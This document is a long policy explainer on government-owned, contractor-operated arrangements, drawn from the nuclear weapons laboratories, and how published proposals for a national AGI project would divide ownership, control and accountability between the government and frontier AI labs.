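# Government-owned, contractor-operated AGI projects and their accountability gaps

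## What government-owned, contractor-operated means

A government-owned, contractor-operated facility, or GOCO, is a laboratory or factory that the government owns and a private organization runs under contract. The government holds title to the land, buildings and equipment. The contractor, which may be a company, a university or a joint venture, hires the staff and manages them day to day. The best-known American examples are the Department of Energy's national laboratories, which design nuclear weapons and run particle accelerators and supercomputers. Sixteen of the department's seventeen laboratories are GOCOs, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia’s Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage*.

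Several proposals would have the US government build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, through private companies under this model. The state would own the project without having to hire the researchers itself, but the people with legal authority would be separate from the people who understand the work. Nuclear sites have operated with that separation for about eighty years, so there is a record of how it works in practice.

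### Ownership, staff, costs and orders

The National Energy Technology Laboratory is the only Energy Department laboratory managed directly by federal employees rather than by a contractor. An ordinary supplier, by contrast, works in its own building with its own staff. A frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) is this kind of supplier when it sells a federal agency access to a model.

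| Form | Who owns the site | Who employs the staff | Who bears the costs | Who gives the orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-run | The government | The government | The government | Federal managers, down to the individual employee |
| GOCO | The government | The contractor | The government, which repays allowable costs and adds a fee | Federal officials set goals and rules; the contractor directs the staff |
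| Contractor-owned and contractor-run | The contractor | The contractor | The contractor, if the price is fixed; the government, if the contract repays costs | The agency specifies what it wants; the contractor decides how to make it |

Real cases don't always fit neatly into one of these rows. The Navy may still reimburse the costs of a shipbuilder that owns its yard, and many private plants contain government equipment. A GOCO is unusual because the government owns the facility and pays for the work but employs almost none of the people who do it. The operator invests little capital, so it mostly risks losing its fee and the next contract.

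Owning a site also does less to settle who owns an AI model than who owns plutonium. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that anyone with a copy can use to run it, and owning the data center does not determine who owns the weights.

### From powder works to Los Alamos

The arrangement grew out of mobilization for the Second World War. From 1940 the War Department built powder and cartridge plants at public expense and hired companies to run them, including Hercules Powder at Radford, Virginia, and Remington Arms at Lake City, Missouri. The Manhattan Project, the program to build the atomic bomb, extended the arrangement to research. At Los Alamos, in New Mexico, the government owned the site, buildings and equipment, and the University of California supplied the employees and managers.

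According to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, the Army's engineers chose the model to attract leading scientists and finish the job. Congress kept the model after the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the program to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, a forerunner of the Energy Department, and let the commission hire contractors to manage the plants it owned so that the program could keep using private companies' expertise.

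The operators have changed since then, in some cases several times. Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of warheads, has been run by AT&T's Western Electric, Martin Marietta (later Lockheed Martin) and now Honeywell, while the government has continued to own the site.

### How the contract works

The legal instrument is the management and operating (M&O) contract. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government-wide rulebook for federal purchasing, defines it in *Subpart 17.6* (2026) as a contract to operate, maintain or support a research, development, special production or testing establishment on the government's behalf. The government must own or control the establishment, which must wholly or principally serve one or more of the agency's major programs. Because control is enough, the definition arguably could cover a data center that the government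 only leases. Only the Energy Department and other agencies with the necessary statutory authority may sign M&O contracts, and the head of the agency must authorize each one in writing. An AGI program at the Department of Commerce, for example, would have to find that authority in existing law or ask Congress for it.

The codified text also lists features that identify an M&O contract. The government works closely with the contractor's staff on matters such as safety, security and cost control. The work is long-term, would need an orderly handover if the contractor changed, and is at least substantially separate from the contractor's other business. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *FAR Overhaul* moves the definition to subpart 17.7 nearly intact but omits these features. The omission may matter for a frontier lab, because its commercial products and government work would draw on the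 same people and code.

Which version of the Federal Acquisition Regulation governs is a little unsettled. George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) explains that agencies apply the rewritten version through class deviations, which are standing permissions to depart from the codified rules, while formal rulemaking continues. Perry and McCabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul (RFO) continues to progress* (2026) reports that the council in charge of the regulation released four rulemakings on June 23, 2026, that together revise more than 20 parts.

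GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025) is the best guide to the working relationship between the government and the contractor. GAO is the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the Energy Department that oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories and plants. Before each fiscal year, NNSA plans what it expects from the contractor and how it will judge the results. Program managers at headquarters define the requirements. The contractor then recruits the staff, assigns the work and runs the site. Much of this is support work such as infrastructure, grounds and security, which generally made up 25 to 50 percent of the costs of the department's management and operating (M&O) contractors in fiscal 2015.

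Most contractors send an invoice and wait for approval, but an M&O contractor draws cash directly from federal accounts under a letter of credit. Its spending is subject to a yearly review of whether the costs were allowable, meaning that the contract lets the government repay them. All of NNSA's M&O contracts are cost-reimbursement contracts, which suit work that the agency cannot define or price well in advance. The amount of work at a site can also change with each year's appropriation.

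The contractor receives a fee on top of its repaid costs. This fee is the contractor's gain, and some or all of it may depend on NNSA's judgment at the end of the year. Fees are small compared with the laboratories' budgets. According to the National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013), the University of California earned less than $10 million a year at Los Alamos while it ran the laboratory alone. The fee rose to about $60 million after NNSA set out to attract industrial bidders. In fiscal 2010, the laboratory received $1.68 billion from the Energy Department for work involving science and engineering.

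Although the contractor operates the site, the government controls many of its decisions. NNSA must approve the contractor's yearly pay raises and the cost of its benefits, and officials told GAO that their guidance lists more than 30 personnel actions that need federal approval or review. Larger subcontracts need the consent of a federal contracting officer. The Department of Energy also issues directives, which are standing orders on how sites operate, and the contract requires the contractor to follow them. The department revises these directives from time to time. In August 2026, it removed requirements it considered outdated or duplicative from a set of them, according to its *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026).

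The White House's *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026), an executive order of April 30, makes fixed-price contracts, rather than contracts that repay costs, the default across the government. A contracting officer who wants another kind of contract must justify it in writing to the head of the agency. At the Energy Department, the agency head or a delegate must also approve any such contract above $10 million. Research and development contracts are exempt from the approval requirement and from the order's push to renegotiate existing contracts, but they still need the written justification. Barber (2026), in *Trump order seeks shift to firm fixed-price government contracts*, wrote that the order could affect sites across the nuclear weapons complex, where cost-plus contracts are common. The exemption probably covers the research laboratories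 and would probably cover an AGI project. It is less clear whether it covers a plant that mainly manufactures things.

### Who answers for Los Alamos

The Secretary of Energy, a cabinet member, is at the top of the chain of oversight. NNSA, a separately organized agency within the department, is below the Secretary and has its own Administrator. Its program offices in and around Washington and in Albuquerque direct the mission work. Federal staff in the Los Alamos Field Office, at the laboratory, supervise the contractor day to day and look after the contract, safety and security. The field office's name is on the yearly evaluation, most recently NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025), which covers the twelve months to September 30, 2025.

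The federal workforce ends there. The operating contractor is Triad National Security, LLC, whose three members are the University of California, Texas A&M University and Battelle Memorial Institute, a nonprofit research organization. NNSA's award announcement also named supporting firms, including Fluor Federal Services, Longenecker & Associates and a unit of the shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls (NNSA, 2018). Triad's arrival ended what Leone's *Triad Takes Over at Los Alamos* called a decade-long experiment in running the laboratory as a for-profit business. NNSA later exercised all five of the contract's option periods, which extends it to October 2028 (NNSA, 2022).

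A company of this kind has few assets apart from its contract, so the agency needs some leverage over the institutions behind it. The Los Alamos contract, NNSA's *Solicitation, Offer and Award*, has clauses headed "Performance Guarantee(s)" and "Responsible Corporate Official" as well as "Accountability" and "NNSA Oversight." The same institutions are often behind several contracts. According to the Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026), Battelle holds or shares seven of the department's sixteen M&O contracts for laboratories.

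A different company, N3B, cleans up old contamination at Los Alamos under a contract from the department's environmental office. Two of its owners, Stoller Newport News Nuclear and Longenecker, were also supporting firms on Triad's 2018 team. Subcontractors do a significant share of all work in the weapons complex. An electrician at Los Alamos may therefore work for a subcontractor of a company that is owned by three institutions and answers to a field office of an agency within a department.

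In fiscal 2022, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had roughly 33 management and operating (M&O) contractor employees for each federal one. GAO counted about 59,000 M&O contractor staff across NNSA's eight sites, compared with a federal workforce of about 1,800 full-time equivalents, including headquarters. NNSA committed about $18 billion to its M&O contracts in fiscal 2023.

### Federally funded research and development centers

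Los Alamos is also a federally funded research and development center, or FFRDC. The label describes a research organization's relationship with its sponsoring agency, regardless of who owns the buildings. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026), a Congressional Research Service report, sets out the terms. The center must meet a special long-term research need that neither the government's own staff nor existing contractors could meet as effectively. It may get more access to government and supplier data, some of it sensitive or proprietary, than an ordinary contractor does.

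In return for its privileged access, a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) must act in the public interest with objectivity and independence, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, and disclose its activities fully to its sponsor. It may not use that access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. Before creating an FFRDC, an agency must make sure it has the expertise to review the center's performance. This could be the hardest condition for an AGI sponsor to meet, because so much of the relevant expertise is in the companies it would be reviewing.

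Gallo counts 41 FFRDCs under 12 sponsoring agencies as of February 2026. The Department of Energy sponsors 16 and the Department of Defense sponsors 10. FFRDCs performed more than $31 billion of federally financed research and development in fiscal 2024. Their share of that work rose from 5 percent in 1953 to 17 percent in 2024.

FFRDCs and GOCOs overlap heavily but not completely. The Department of Energy listed 24 M&O contracts in July 2026, of which 16 were for FFRDCs. The other eight cover places such as the Pantex Plant in Texas, where workers assemble and take apart warheads, and the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, which stores crude oil. Some FFRDCs are not GOCOs, such as those the RAND Corporation runs for the Pentagon from its own offices.

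### The case for contractor operation

The first reason to use a contractor is to recruit talent, as it was in 1943. Many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply to a contractor's employees, so the operator can recruit people whom the civil service would lose. The same argument applies to AGI with little change, because frontier labs already employ the researchers a national project would want, at salaries far above any federal pay scale.

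Supporters also say the arrangement lets scientists be more candid. Sandia National Laboratories describes contractor scientists as largely insulated from political pressure and therefore free to speak out as "honest brokers." Sandia is not a neutral source, and the insulation is limited because the agency that receives the unwelcome advice also grades the contractor every year. Still, a weapons designer employed by a university has somewhat more room to contradict an official than that official's subordinate would.

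Continuity is the other main argument. FFRDC contracts can run for five years and then renew, and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964. When an operator changes, the staff can stay. In the 2000s, the handovers at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore abruptly moved thousands of people off the University of California's payroll and onto less generous benefits. The National Research Council nonetheless found no rise in departures among scientists and engineers, apart from layoffs at Livermore. A Los Alamos scientist put that lab's attrition at about 4 percent a year.

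Some of these advantages have weakened. The same study found scientists and managers spending their time getting permission to work from home, take a computer off-site or buy office supplies, which the committee read as a symptom of declining trust. NNSA's own review in 2022 concluded that its controls on contractor pay were hurting recruitment. Yet members of Congress and GAO have complained for decades about too little supervision. Gallo records complaints of both too much and too little, and both can be true, because an agency that approves many small decisions may still know too little about the large ones.

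One reason the codified rules give for using a government facility is that private enterprise is "unable or unwilling" to use its own. That was plainly true for a bomb laboratory in 1943, but it is harder to argue for AGI, because frontier labs have built or rented enormous computing sites with private money. The case for a government-owned site would therefore have to rest on national defense or on the agency's need to control the work.

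### Accountability gaps

An accountability gap exists when the agency and the contractor can each blame the other for a harm or decision, or when no outsider can see or penalize it. Many failures don't create such a gap. For example, if a contractor's guards leave a gate open and the agency cuts the contractor's fee, the contractor has been held accountable.

Suppose instead that a foreign intelligence service copies a model's weights from a government-owned data center. The contractor says it followed the security plan the agency approved, and the agency says the contractor ran the machines. Both may be right. Construction at nuclear sites raises a more ordinary version of the same problem. In another 2025 report, GAO noted that the federal government must determine whether the overall prices of M&O contracts, including subcontracts, are fair and reasonable, while the contractors estimate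 what certain subcontracted work should cost. When a building costs far more than estimated, each side has part of the explanation.

Gaps in visibility can arise without secrecy. A second GAO report titled *National Nuclear Security Administration*, published in July 2025, covers the cost of weapons programs. Each M&O contractor keeps its accounts in its own way, as federal cost standards allow, so NNSA and Congress have had trouble adding up the total for programs that span several sites. Congress ordered a common system of financial reporting, to the extent practicable, by December 2020. When the report was published, GAO still counted 17 unfinished recommendations for making that system work.

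## How AGI proposals would divide ownership and control

Published plans for a national AGI project focus mostly on whether the government should take part, and cover the contract in much less detail. They can still be compared by who would own the computers and model weights, who would employ the researchers, and who could start a training run, stop it, or deploy the finished model.

The best-known official call for such a project came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Its 2024 report urged a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (Hastings-Woodhouse 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The comparison doesn't specify who would own or run the project. The original Manhattan Project ran Los Alamos as a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory, so a new one could well do the same,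 but people also use the phrase for a government-run laboratory or a merger of private companies under federal direction.

### The defense-contractor model

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in June 2024 that the government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. "The Project," part IV of his *Situational Awareness*, is more a forecast than a design. He allowed that the military might end up employing the labs' researchers, but he expected "a more suave orchestration." The Department of Defense might deal with the labs as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or the government, the labs and the big cloud companies might form a joint venture through defense contracts. He expected the labs to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure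 location.

A lab that worked the way Boeing usually does would keep its own buildings, computers and employees, and the government would own whatever the contract required the lab to deliver. The analogy is loose because defense contractors don't always own their plants. Lockheed Martin, for example, assembles the F-35 fighter in a Texas plant that the Air Force owns. The analogy is even looser for the product, because a manufacturer no longer has an aircraft once the Air Force takes delivery, while a lab that delivers a model can keep a copy of the weights unless the contract forbids it. In a joint venture, the founding agreement would have to specify who owned what. Aschenbrenner calls such details "a story for another day."

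Aschenbrenner is much firmer about control. He argues that no chief executive should have sole command of superintelligence (AI much smarter than people), any more than of a nuclear arsenal. He adds that courts, constitutional limits and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained government power for centuries, whereas the special governance structures of AI labs failed their first test. This is a good argument for public authority over the project, but those restraints work mainly on officials, and the people who understood the model would be a contractor's employees. Aschenbrenner also suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, because Congress and even the vice president knew nothing of the Manhattan Project. This would give Congress someone to question, though not necessarily the person who ran the training.

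In a note, he concedes that his version would be "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction, since companies make parts for nuclear weapons but never possess a finished one. Contractor employees do assemble complete warheads at the Pantex Plant, but the government owns both the site and the warheads. AI development has no equivalent final step that the government could keep for itself, because whoever trains the model has the complete model as soon as training ends.

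Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, develops the defense analogy in more detail in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). He proposes a partnership between the United States, allied democracies and companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, modeled on the Joint Strike Fighter program, which produced the F-35 with Lockheed Martin as lead contractor. Allies joined that program in three tiers, and their tier affected how much technology they received and how early they got the aircraft. The AI partners would likewise pool money to buy chips and build a computing cluster in the United States, where American security agencies would protect it.

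Belfield considers several ways of sharing decisions, including voting weighted by contribution, as at the International Monetary Fund. He expects the US government to reject them all because they risk deadlock or the US being outvoted. More likely, the US government would decide, and the allies and companies would have a right to be told about decisions and comment on them. Their main leverage would be the threat to leave. That threat would give them some influence because Dutch, Taiwanese, Japanese and South Korean firms control much of the chip supply chain, but it is poorly suited to holding anyone accountable for a particular decision.

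The finished model could stay at the central site, with users in member countries sending it requests. Or the partnership could transfer the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country and monitor them for copying and for retraining that would add dangerous abilities. Belfield compares this to an enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations. However, inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing what remains, which wouldn't work for copied model weights because the original stays in place. Each license would also add another organization that could blame the others for a leak.

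Belfield prefers a partnership to outright nationalization for practical reasons. Buying the companies at market value would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would bring long lawsuits. Executives and staff also want the companies to profit from AI, because much of their pay is in shares. He ranks his allied project above private and purely national ones for legitimacy, safety and resistance to misuse, but last for feasibility. He also acknowledges that the F-35 program became notorious for delays and overspending.

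### Energy Department supervision with private operation

The plan that most closely resembles the national laboratories is *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that works on AI and national security. It draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence officers and data center builders. The Harrises asked officials from dozens of departments and agencies who should own a national project, and concluded that if one department had to oversee it, it would probably be the Department of Energy. The department has experience with supercomputers, infrastructure, security and nonproliferation, but little with the kind of computer that trains modern AI. It has since begun working with AI companies on its Genesis Mission, a program to speed up science with AI.

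Most of the energy, defense and security specialists Harris and Harris interviewed, including some in government, doubted that the government could run the project day to day, because the field moves too fast. The pair would therefore limit the department to high-level supervision, plus close monitoring of security, the control of AI systems and the chain of command. The frontier labs would do the technical work. On paper, the department works with its operating contractors in roughly this way, but in practice it also controls many smaller decisions.

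According to a footnote, the department could also sponsor a consortium of FFRDCs to oversee the project. The consortium would supervise the labs rather than replace them, so contractors would oversee other contractors on the government's behalf. That might be the quickest way to find enough expertise, since an FFRDC can pay more than the civil service, but it would put another organization between the Secretary of Energy and the people training the model. Harris and Harris worry about this kind of distance, and want officials to be able to talk directly to researchers without going through executives and policy teams. Their sources told them that some labs carefully filter what they tell the government.

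The plan differs most from a GOCO in its funding. The big cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, which Harris and Harris put at almost 20 percent of federal discretionary spending. They think a national project would cost significantly more than that each year, far above NNSA's roughly $18 billion in operating contracts. They doubt that Congress would fund all of it, so under their plan private investors would continue to pay for improvements in AI capabilities. Once the project had a model it knew it could sell securely, the investors would receive the profits, perhaps in proportion to each lab's market value at the time of the merger. The government would pay for security, AI control and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund.

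This would change the private side's incentives. A nuclear laboratory's operator earns its fee whether or not the work has commercial value, but investors who had put in hundreds of billions of dollars would want sales. That would put pressure on whoever certified models as safe to sell. Harris and Harris acknowledge a risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. They also conclude that the project needs new data centers, because early research suggests that engineers cannot make existing ones secure enough. Their plan leaves open whether the government or the investors would own the new ones, which would largely determine whether the project was a GOCO.

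### A board with the power to stop training

Hastings-Woodhouse assumes the government has already brought AGI development into one project under its direct control, and takes no position on whether it should. She focuses on how such a project would detect danger and stop, and her plan for this is the most specific one published.

Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts whose decisions would bind the project. Before a large training run, the technical team would have to present the board with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that going ahead was acceptably safe. The board would vote again after the main phase of training, before staff used the model internally, and each time someone wanted to give the model access to more systems, data or computing power. Each approval would need a supermajority. The closest existing body in the nuclear weapons complex,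 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, has weaker powers because the Energy Department must respond to its recommendations but may reject them.

Anyone on the technical staff could halt a training run immediately through a designated colleague. Extending the pause would need approval from increasingly senior people and finally from the board. The president could also order a halt through the same designated person, since the data center would have no connection to outside networks and couldn't be switched off remotely. The board would judge only technical safety, while the wider government would decide how to use the model strategically. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that the two are hard to separate, because fear of falling behind a rival could make board members more tolerant of risk.

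Her plan assumes that contractors work on the site. The board would have the same access as the contractors, whose staff could use the project's channel for dissent. But she does not choose a form of contract, and the choice could affect whether anyone used the power to stop. Under a contract that repays costs, the government would keep paying the staff during a pause, but under a fixed-price contract, an engineer who stopped a run on a suspicion would cost their employer money every day of the pause. Federal law protects contractor employees who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety." Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that this would be enough, because the timing and likelihood of AI dangers are hard to prove in advance. She points to a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

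### Plans that borrow the national-laboratory label

Some proposals for a "national laboratory" describe a quite different kind of institution. The Federation of American Scientists, in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, wants the Commerce Department to sponsor a new FFRDC that would test AI models, develop standards, look for security flaws and advise on export controls. An outside organization would run the lab under contract. The lab would mostly study models that companies had already trained, and the companies would keep their weights, computers and researchers. Commerce already sponsors one FFRDC, for cybersecurity, and the department would not need the special authority that an M&O contract requires.

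The proposed laboratory is also far smaller than an AGI project. A prototype would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The federation compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, an FFRDC with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Recent FFRDCs have taken about 18 months to set up, which is a long time in AI.

New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most federal employees, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. An FFRDC could narrow this gap but not close it, and the federation hopes that the freedom to choose important problems and publish the results would attract researchers despite the remaining difference. An AGI project that treated its methods as military secrets could not offer the same freedom to publish, so it would probably have to match industry pay.

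Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, also invoke the national laboratories. If OpenAI and Anthropic failed financially, the government would take them over and split them. Research and product development would become a public institution "akin to national labs," supervised by Congress. Computing would be run like a water or power utility, with local or regional owners and regulated rates. Such a failure was hypothetical when they wrote, since both companies had filed to go public only that June.

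Despite its label, Schneier and Sanders's proposal is for a government-run project. It would turn the companies into "US government agencies" and align their pay with the civil service. The resulting institution would most resemble the National Energy Technology Laboratory, the Energy Department's only federally run laboratory. The public would own the models, and officials would be responsible for them, with no contractor to blame. But the government would lose the flexibility over pay that led it to use contractors. Schneier and Sanders don't want the new agencies to pursue AGI, so they can accept that some researchers would leave.

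### Compelling a company to take part

Most of these plans assume the companies agree to join. If one refused, the government's most likely tool would be the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Hastings-Woodhouse reads the act as letting the executive branch make a company accept a contract that is "necessary and appropriate to promote the national defense." The act also lets the president control the distribution of scarce materials, services and facilities. The government could effectively ban frontier training elsewhere, without taking over any company, by allocating enough of the country's advanced computing power to its own project.

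It is uncertain whether the act would extend that far. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that people dispute such uses, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Belfield describes the law more narrowly, as a way to make companies fill government orders before others. An order to put existing federal work first would do little to a lab with no government contract, while an order to accept a new contract could bring the lab into the project. Most of the act's powers also lapse unless Congress periodically renews them.

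Under a compelled contract, the lab would still own its buildings and employ its staff, and the government would get a claim on the work, so the contract alone would not create a GOCO. Researchers could resign, and some might join a foreign competitor. Responsibility would also be harder to assign than under a voluntary agreement, because a company that had objected to the work could, with some justification, blame the government for any failure.

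Congress has considered going as far as nationalization, but only as an option to study. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in September 2025. The bill would create a testing program in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The program would also develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures," if artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise. This clause would not authorize the department to take over anything, and Congress would still have to act on the options.

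More immediately, the bill would require developers to give the Energy Secretary their code, training data and model weights on request. A company that refused could not deploy its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The government could therefore hold a copy of a model that a private company had built and still owned. If the weights later appeared abroad, investigators would have to work out which copy the thief had taken before anyone could assign blame.

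### Control without ownership

Some analysts think the government will get most of what it wants from AI companies without owning them, an approach they call soft nationalization. Officials would take outright ownership only as a last resort. They would first add controls one at a time, such as reporting rules, security clearances, licenses for large training runs or government seats on company boards, until a private lab behaved in important ways like a public one.

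*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 article in The Cairo Review, describes how government control of AI labs might grow in the United States. The government would first require information about models and computing clusters, then attach conditions to training and release, and later bring the labs into classified work with guaranteed access to chips and power. The 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, had already used the Defense Production Act to make developers share safety-test results. A June 2026 order rejected licensing but set up a voluntary 30-day period in which agencies can examine new models before release.

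Two other events in 2026 made the idea more plausible. The Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over military uses of Anthropic's model Claude, and the government directed a temporary restriction on access to another Anthropic model, Fable 5, after officials concluded that users could get around its safeguards. Amazon's cloud business reportedly raised the alarm, and Anthropic argued that the problem was too limited to justify broad restrictions. The Cairo Review concludes that cloud providers, labs, intelligence agencies and the White House improvised the decision.

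The government has good reasons to prefer this route. A takeover would raise difficult questions about compensation, intellectual property, antitrust law and the Constitution, and officials can often get access or security improvements without answering them. The term is rather broad, though. Drug companies and airlines also need official permission for much of what they do, but few people would say the government has nationalized them.

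Accountability may be least clear under soft nationalization. An operating contractor at a nuclear site has a written contract, a yearly evaluation and a fee that the agency can cut. A lab that changes its plans after a call from the White House may have none of these. If the change turned out badly, the company could say it had followed the government's wishes, and officials could say the company had made the choice.

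### How likely forecasters think each form is

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a three-hour online workshop in which 11 participants put probabilities on these outcomes. Six were professional forecasters and five were experts on US AI policy, with experience at places such as the Defense Department, the CIA and an Energy Department laboratory. Participants first made estimates alone. They then saw one another's estimates and reasons under pseudonyms, looked at data on 35 earlier American technologies, discussed their disagreements and gave final figures. The organizers averaged the results because the method does not push people toward a consensus.

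Participants estimated the chance that a government-led project would build and acquire the first AI system that makes research on AI algorithms ten times faster, assuming that someone in the United States would develop it by the end of 2035. To count as government-led, a project had to let the government decide when development started and stopped, receive the finished model, and decide how to use it. A company could still do all the training and keep a copy.

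The average answer was 34 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 11 to 61 percent. The policy experts gave 40 percent and the forecasters 28. Participants divided the total as follows:

| Form of government-led project | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Consortium of two or more labs | 14% |
| Single private contractor | 9% |
| Government lab | 4% |
| Nationalization of a private lab during the project | 4% |
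| Legal compulsion of a private lab | 3% |

Participants favored a consortium partly because the government would not want to favor one company over the others, and because it might be able to coordinate the labs without paying for all the work. Their main worry about a consortium was rivalry between the companies. They thought a government lab was unlikely because existing ones are far behind the industry in computing power and especially talent. If a government-led project did build the system, they estimated a 46 percent chance of military or intelligence control and slightly better than even odds of control by a civilian agency such as the Energy Department.

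The workshop counted any lab that a federal agency mostly owned as a government lab, and gave Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which a contractor operates, as an example. The 4 percent chance for a government lab would therefore include a GOCO with a single site, as well as laboratories that federal employees run. The 9 percent for a private contractor is not the chance of a GOCO, because that category covered work that stayed in a private lab from beginning to end.

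Some consortia could also be GOCOs, and so could a government lab that took over a private project partway through. The categories that could include GOCOs add up to 22 percent, but nobody asked the participants how much of that share they would assign to contractor-run sites. The GOCO share of their forecast could be anywhere from almost nothing to 22 percent.

The total also depends on which historical comparison is used. The government led 78 percent of the very large projects in the workshop's data but 23 percent of past AI developments. Giving all five groups of technologies equal weight produced an estimate of 59 percent, far above the participants' own. The participants changed their estimates only a little after seeing the data and hearing one another's arguments, so their disagreements probably reflect different views of American politics more than missing information.

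### Which plans are really GOCOs

None of the published plans commits to both a government-controlled site and a private operator under an operating contract. Harris and Harris come closest, and Hastings-Woodhouse's project could take this form if the government chose the right contract. The others use a contract without a government-owned site, or replace the contractor with a public agency. The table lists only plans for an institution, so it omits S. 2938 and soft nationalization.

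| Plan | Relation to a GOCO | What the plan settles | Accountability terms it leaves blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris and Harris | Closest: Energy Department supervision, private day-to-day operation | The government funds security, AI control and oversight; investors share the profits | Who owns the data centers and weights; how to grade, penalize or replace the operator; who pays for harm |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | Compatible: direct government control, with contractors on site | Who can stop training; which steps need the board's approval | Type of contract and fee; who bears the cost of a pause; how to replace the operator; who pays for harm |
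| Aschenbrenner | Contract only in the Boeing version; undecided for a joint venture | Government command; Senate confirmation suggested for key officials | Who owns the weights; how officials supervise the labs; fees and penalties; who pays for harm |
| Belfield | Contract only: an allied partnership with shared computers | Washington decides; US agencies provide security; licensees may hold weights | Fees and penalties; public access to records; who pays if a licensee leaks the model |
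| Federation of American Scientists | Contract only: an FFRDC that tests other organizations' models | Commerce sponsors the laboratory; FFRDC rules on independence apply | The operator and its fee; who answers for a dangerous model that passes the tests |
| Schneier and Sanders | Not a GOCO: government-run, with pay aligned to the civil service | Congress oversees research; regulators control computing charges | Terms of the takeover; who approves a release; who pays for harm |

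## Which decisions a contractor may not make

Federal agencies may hire contractors for almost any kind of work, but law and policy reserve some decisions, called inherently governmental functions, for government employees. The rules do not mention AI, and few published plans for AGI projects identify which decisions fall into this category, so whoever drafted the contract for such a project would have to work that out.

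### The definition and the list

The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998, or FAIR Act, defines an inherently governmental function as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. The act mainly requires agencies to publish yearly lists of the work their staff do that a contractor could do instead, and agencies may leave inherently governmental functions off these lists.

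The ban is in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 7.5* and predates the act. A rule in the Federal Register (1996) added it to the regulation to carry out an earlier policy letter. Subpart 7.5 gives 20 examples of reserved functions, including commanding military forces, conducting foreign relations, determining agency policy, directing intelligence operations, deciding what government property to dispose of, and awarding or ending contracts. Before an agency asks for bids, its head or a designated official must confirm in writing that none of the work is inherently governmental. The White House's Office of Management and Budget can overrule the agency's classification.

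The fullest guidance is *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011), issued by the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, part of the Office of Management and Budget. It keeps the FAIR Act's definition and spells out what it covers. Only officials may bind the United States to a course of action, advance its interests by military or diplomatic means, or significantly affect the life, liberty or property of private persons. Only they may exert "ultimate control" over federal property, including intangible property, which would presumably cover government-owned model weights. The letter was first addressed to civilian agencies, but the office's 2012 correction addressed it to all executive agencies, so it also applies to the Pentagon.

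The codified rules for management and operating (M&O) contracts do not allow them to cover directing federal staff, using police or regulatory powers (apart from guarding the site), determining basic government policy, or running the agency day to day.

### Two tests and two categories in between

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of "Inherently Governmental Function" in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance* (2014), the policy letter mainly added two tests and a new category of "critical" functions. A function that meets either test is inherently governmental. One test is whether the work uses the sovereign power of the United States. Under this test, only officials may arrest someone or sentence a convicted person to prison, however little judgment the task takes.

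The other test is about discretion, and it matters more for an AGI project. A contractor may not make a choice that commits the government to one course of action over another, unless existing rules already limit the acceptable choices and officials oversee the decision and, where necessary, give final approval. Within those limits, contractors can use a good deal of judgment. They may choose their techniques, decide "what research alternatives to explore" within the scope of the contract, and decide "how frequently to test," which covers most of a frontier lab researcher's daily work.

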